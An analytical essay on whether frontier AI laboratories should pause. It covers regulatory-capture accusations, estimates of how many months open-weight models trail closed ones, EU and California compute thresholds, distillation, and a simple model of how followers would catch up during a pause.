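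Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a pause but proposed legislation that would include testing, outside evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supported the three bills Amodei backed for this purpose (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), although he hadn't read their full texts. Both also want states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas of AI safety.

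They disagree about whether this is enough. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and Anthropic can pull its competitors towards better practices by staying at the front. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and points out that by staying at the front the company also pushes its rivals to go faster. In 2023 he valued the lead of a few laboratories because it left someone to control, but he doesn't trust those laboratories to use their lead well unless forced to.

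### Who gains from the rules

Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open-weight models. It was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign a July 2026 open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the letter, and Google and OpenAI signed it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics then accused Anthropic of wanting to shield its business from competition. Axios reported that David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, was among those who warned of regulatory capture. He feared that safety rules would entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

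At a Senate hearing in May 2023, around the time of the memo, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked for mandatory licences for powerful models. He suggested a threshold based on compute or, ideally, capabilities, so that the rules would spare newcomers and open-source developers. Critics immediately accused him of wanting to keep out rivals. Mowshowitz replied that he too would oppose such regulation if he saw no risk of AI killing everyone or taking control of the future.

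Amodei's call for a slowdown revived suspicion about the motives behind such proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the proposal may be sincere but thinks the extra time would also help the leading laboratories strategically. Neither point is an argument that controls would fail. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

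Some Chinese critics see a plan to get rid of open models altogether. 凤凰网's *我们需要警惕一种情形* (2026), a commentary that a user uploaded to the Chinese news portal ifeng, argues that perhaps only two to five laboratories could afford resident evaluators, audits and release permits. It also cites figures from Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, to show how much is at stake: open and closed models process about the same amount of text, but closed models earn around $120 billion a year and open ones $30 billion. A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, objected on more political grounds. In a blog post translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he wrote that everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI, and that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

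The charge fits some measures better than others. Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese open-weight models, though he admitted it would protect American AI companies from competition. The testing he supports would also apply to closed models, and would exempt less capable models from startups and universities. The charge is stronger against chip controls and action on distillation, which would fall mainly on the Chinese companies that offer the cheapest alternatives to Anthropic's products. But those measures would hold back the developers closest behind, which would reduce competition and might also make a slowdown possible. Nvidia has a commercial interest on the other side, since free models create demand for its chips. Some of the strongest supporters of controls, such as Lifland and Mowshowitz, have no closed model to protect and want stricter limits than Anthropic does.

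## How far behind open models are, and what they depend on

How much a pause can achieve depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Sernau's evidence on this was mostly chatbots like Vicuna, made by fine-tuning LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers. Later in May 2023, a team at Berkeley tested how much ability this method passes on. One of the team, Xinyang Geng, had also worked on Koala, another model on Sernau's timeline.

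For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

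But on tests with right and wrong answers, covering general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than the base models they came from, and sometimes worse. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. The crowd workers had mostly been rewarding style. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method with the same overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, but got the content completely wrong.

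Imitation did work for a narrow skill. A model trained on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues thought that broad imitation would need a far larger and more varied dataset than anyone had collected. So the study supports Mowshowitz's criticism of the memo, but it doesn't show that imitation fails at every scale.

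### Measuring the lag

Later researchers measured the lag in months. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly better than that model. In October 2025, they had used the same index to estimate the lag for the period since January 2023.

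*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, measures the lag as the time between the first closed model to pass a given benchmark score and the first open model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. The post covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private.

Two government bodies run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave models 70 short problems and several simulated networks to attack, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of abilities. A pseudonymous blogger, scaling01 (2026), estimated the lag of Kimi K3 just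 after its launch in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The table also includes two narrower results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Combined index, since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Combined index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
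| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
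| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the years since 2022 into three eras and measure how long open models took to match an early closed model in each. In the first, Llama 2, Meta's best open model of mid-2023, scored 39.9 on their tests against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which open models didn't match until July 2024. The next era began with o1-preview, which an updated R1 matched after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

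Three eras are a small sample for establishing a trend, and the result depends on which model starts each one. Measured from GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the tests than Opus 4.5, the latest catch-up took six months. The LessWrong analysis even finds that the lag has grown since R1 came out in January 2025. The two findings could both be right, because OpenAI and Anthropic together now release a model every 51 days on average. By the time an open model matches the one that started an era, they have released several more.

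### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must instead have the higher actual score, the average lag rises from four months to six.

The difference between public and private benchmark results is a stronger reason to doubt that open models have nearly caught up. Their lag almost doubles on private tests, which suggests that open developers train more on public questions, or on tasks very like them, than closed developers do. But two problems with private tests could make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often use outside companies to host open models, and those companies sometimes run them badly. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark,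 and has access to most of its problems.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Kimi K3 was only about six weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index, 58% of which is agent tasks and short coding problems. On FrontierMath, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. For this reason, Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* against treating the lag as one number. He expects open models to struggle more in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where useful training data is harder to get than public code. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3's successor overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October. This is real progress, although that index is the most favourable to open models.

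Hacking is one of the abilities regulators worry about most. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in this area by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate covers closed models released up to February 2026, so it excludes the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed, made in April. AISI says it can't predict whether open developers will reproduce those jumps. Developers may also hold this ability back on purpose. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot, which developed the model, reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. But a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. Epoch's researchers found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

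All these figures leave out models that companies have trained but not released, so they understate how far ahead the leaders are. Scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it in April, and in June launched Fable 5, probably a smaller model derived from it. Comparing only public releases would therefore miss about three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so such delays are not new and don't explain why the measured lag has changed.

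The figures in the table give the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. Someone planning a pause also needs a forecast of how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. Scaling01 estimated that they would take 8.6 to 8.8 months from April to match Mythos Preview if Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.ai each kept to their recent trends.

### Who makes open models, and with how much compute

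Three Chinese companies now make most of the leading open-weight models: Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which makes the GLM models. None of the leading models come from the hobbyists in Sernau's memo. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026), and those of K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Western companies still publish weights too, including Mistral with Large 4 and Amazon with Ergo. Meta withheld the weights of its Muse Spark model in April 2026, though it reportedly plans to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

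Two laws set training-compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and keeps its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Epoch's estimates show which models fall above each line:

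| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Above EU line | Above California line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
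| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | Open | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but the table still shows how compute thresholds become less effective over time. Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than GPT-4 but took only about a quarter of the compute to train, so it falls below the EU's threshold while GPT-4 exceeds it. None of the open models in the table reaches California's threshold.

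Kimi K3 is probably large enough to cross the EU's. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. At six operations per active parameter per token, its training would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after

10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Alibaba trained its much smaller Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens in 2024, so Moonshot very likely used at least 16 trillion. Moonshot is much less likely to have used the about 160 trillion needed to reach California's threshold.

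This estimate covers only the base model, and developers now get large gains from later training. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and added much more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. Z.ai wrote in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Sernau was right that developers can keep improving a base model without replacing it, although they no longer do it for $100. A pause that only stopped companies from training new base models would still let them improve existing ones. California's law counts later training towards its threshold, which partly addresses this.

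The EU's duties also apply to Chinese companies that offer a model in Europe. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models don't appear to cover open ones.

### If the closed laboratories stopped

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how open and Chinese developers stay so close to the frontier with much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. The smaller companies can make up for this by finding better methods, copying other developers' methods, or training on the outputs of stronger models.

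The evidence for distillation is much stronger than in 2023. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, more than 600 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used. Distillation can transfer real ability. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, so the size of the base model still matters.

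Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. Distillation can't fully explain how followers keep up, because they also do large amounts of reinforcement learning themselves. Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation overlook the practice tasks that reinforcement learning requires. The leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new tasks, and their followers, many of them in China, buy them later at a steep discount. If so, a pause might also leave suppliers with fewer new tasks to resell.

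Open developers have ideas of their own. DeepSeek invented a more efficient way for models to keep track of long texts and a widely copied method of reinforcement learning. Moonshot changed how the layers of a model pass information to each other, and matched the performance of the usual design with 20% less training compute. But OpenAI and Google developed most of the biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models. Several other developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, which suggests that knowing something is possible helps a lot. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 until at least the end of 2025 was American.

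The supply of chips would also limit developers trying to catch up. Epoch thinks China's chip shortage makes the gap between American and Chinese models unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may actually be widening. But developers can still make progress during a shortage, and a pause by the closed laboratories wouldn't take away the chips their rivals already have, so open developers would probably keep advancing, though more slowly than they do now.

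An example shows why the followers' speed matters. Suppose only the closed laboratories pause, for six months. Let *L* be the followers' lag in months when the pause begins, and *s* their speed, where 1 means a month's worth of normal frontier progress every month. They reach the paused frontier after *L* / *s* months, and when the pause ends they are 6*s* − *L* months ahead of it, or still behind if that number is negative.

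| Lag at the start | Speed | Time to reach the paused frontier | Position after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 4 months | 2 months ahead |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 8 months | 1 month behind |
| 7.5 months | 1 | 7.5 months | 1.5 months behind |
| 10 months | 1 | 10 months | 4 months behind |

The first row is the case that opponents of a pause have in mind, and it requires followers to be as close as Epoch's average suggests and to lose nothing when the leaders stop. The third row takes a four-month public lag and adds the three and a half months between Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. With that gap, the followers don't overtake the leaders within six months even at full speed. They would overtake sooner on coding, where they are closest, than on the private tests where they are furthest behind.

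If the pause also applies to the followers, they can catch up with the leaders but must then stop at the same level, so the pause no longer gives anyone the lead.

A longer pause depends much more on including the developers of open models. If they start ten months behind and advance at half speed, they still pass the paused frontier after 20 months. The closed laboratories might manage a six-month pause alone, but for the many years Lifland has in mind, they would need Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek to stop as well, or a way to limit those companies' supply of chips.
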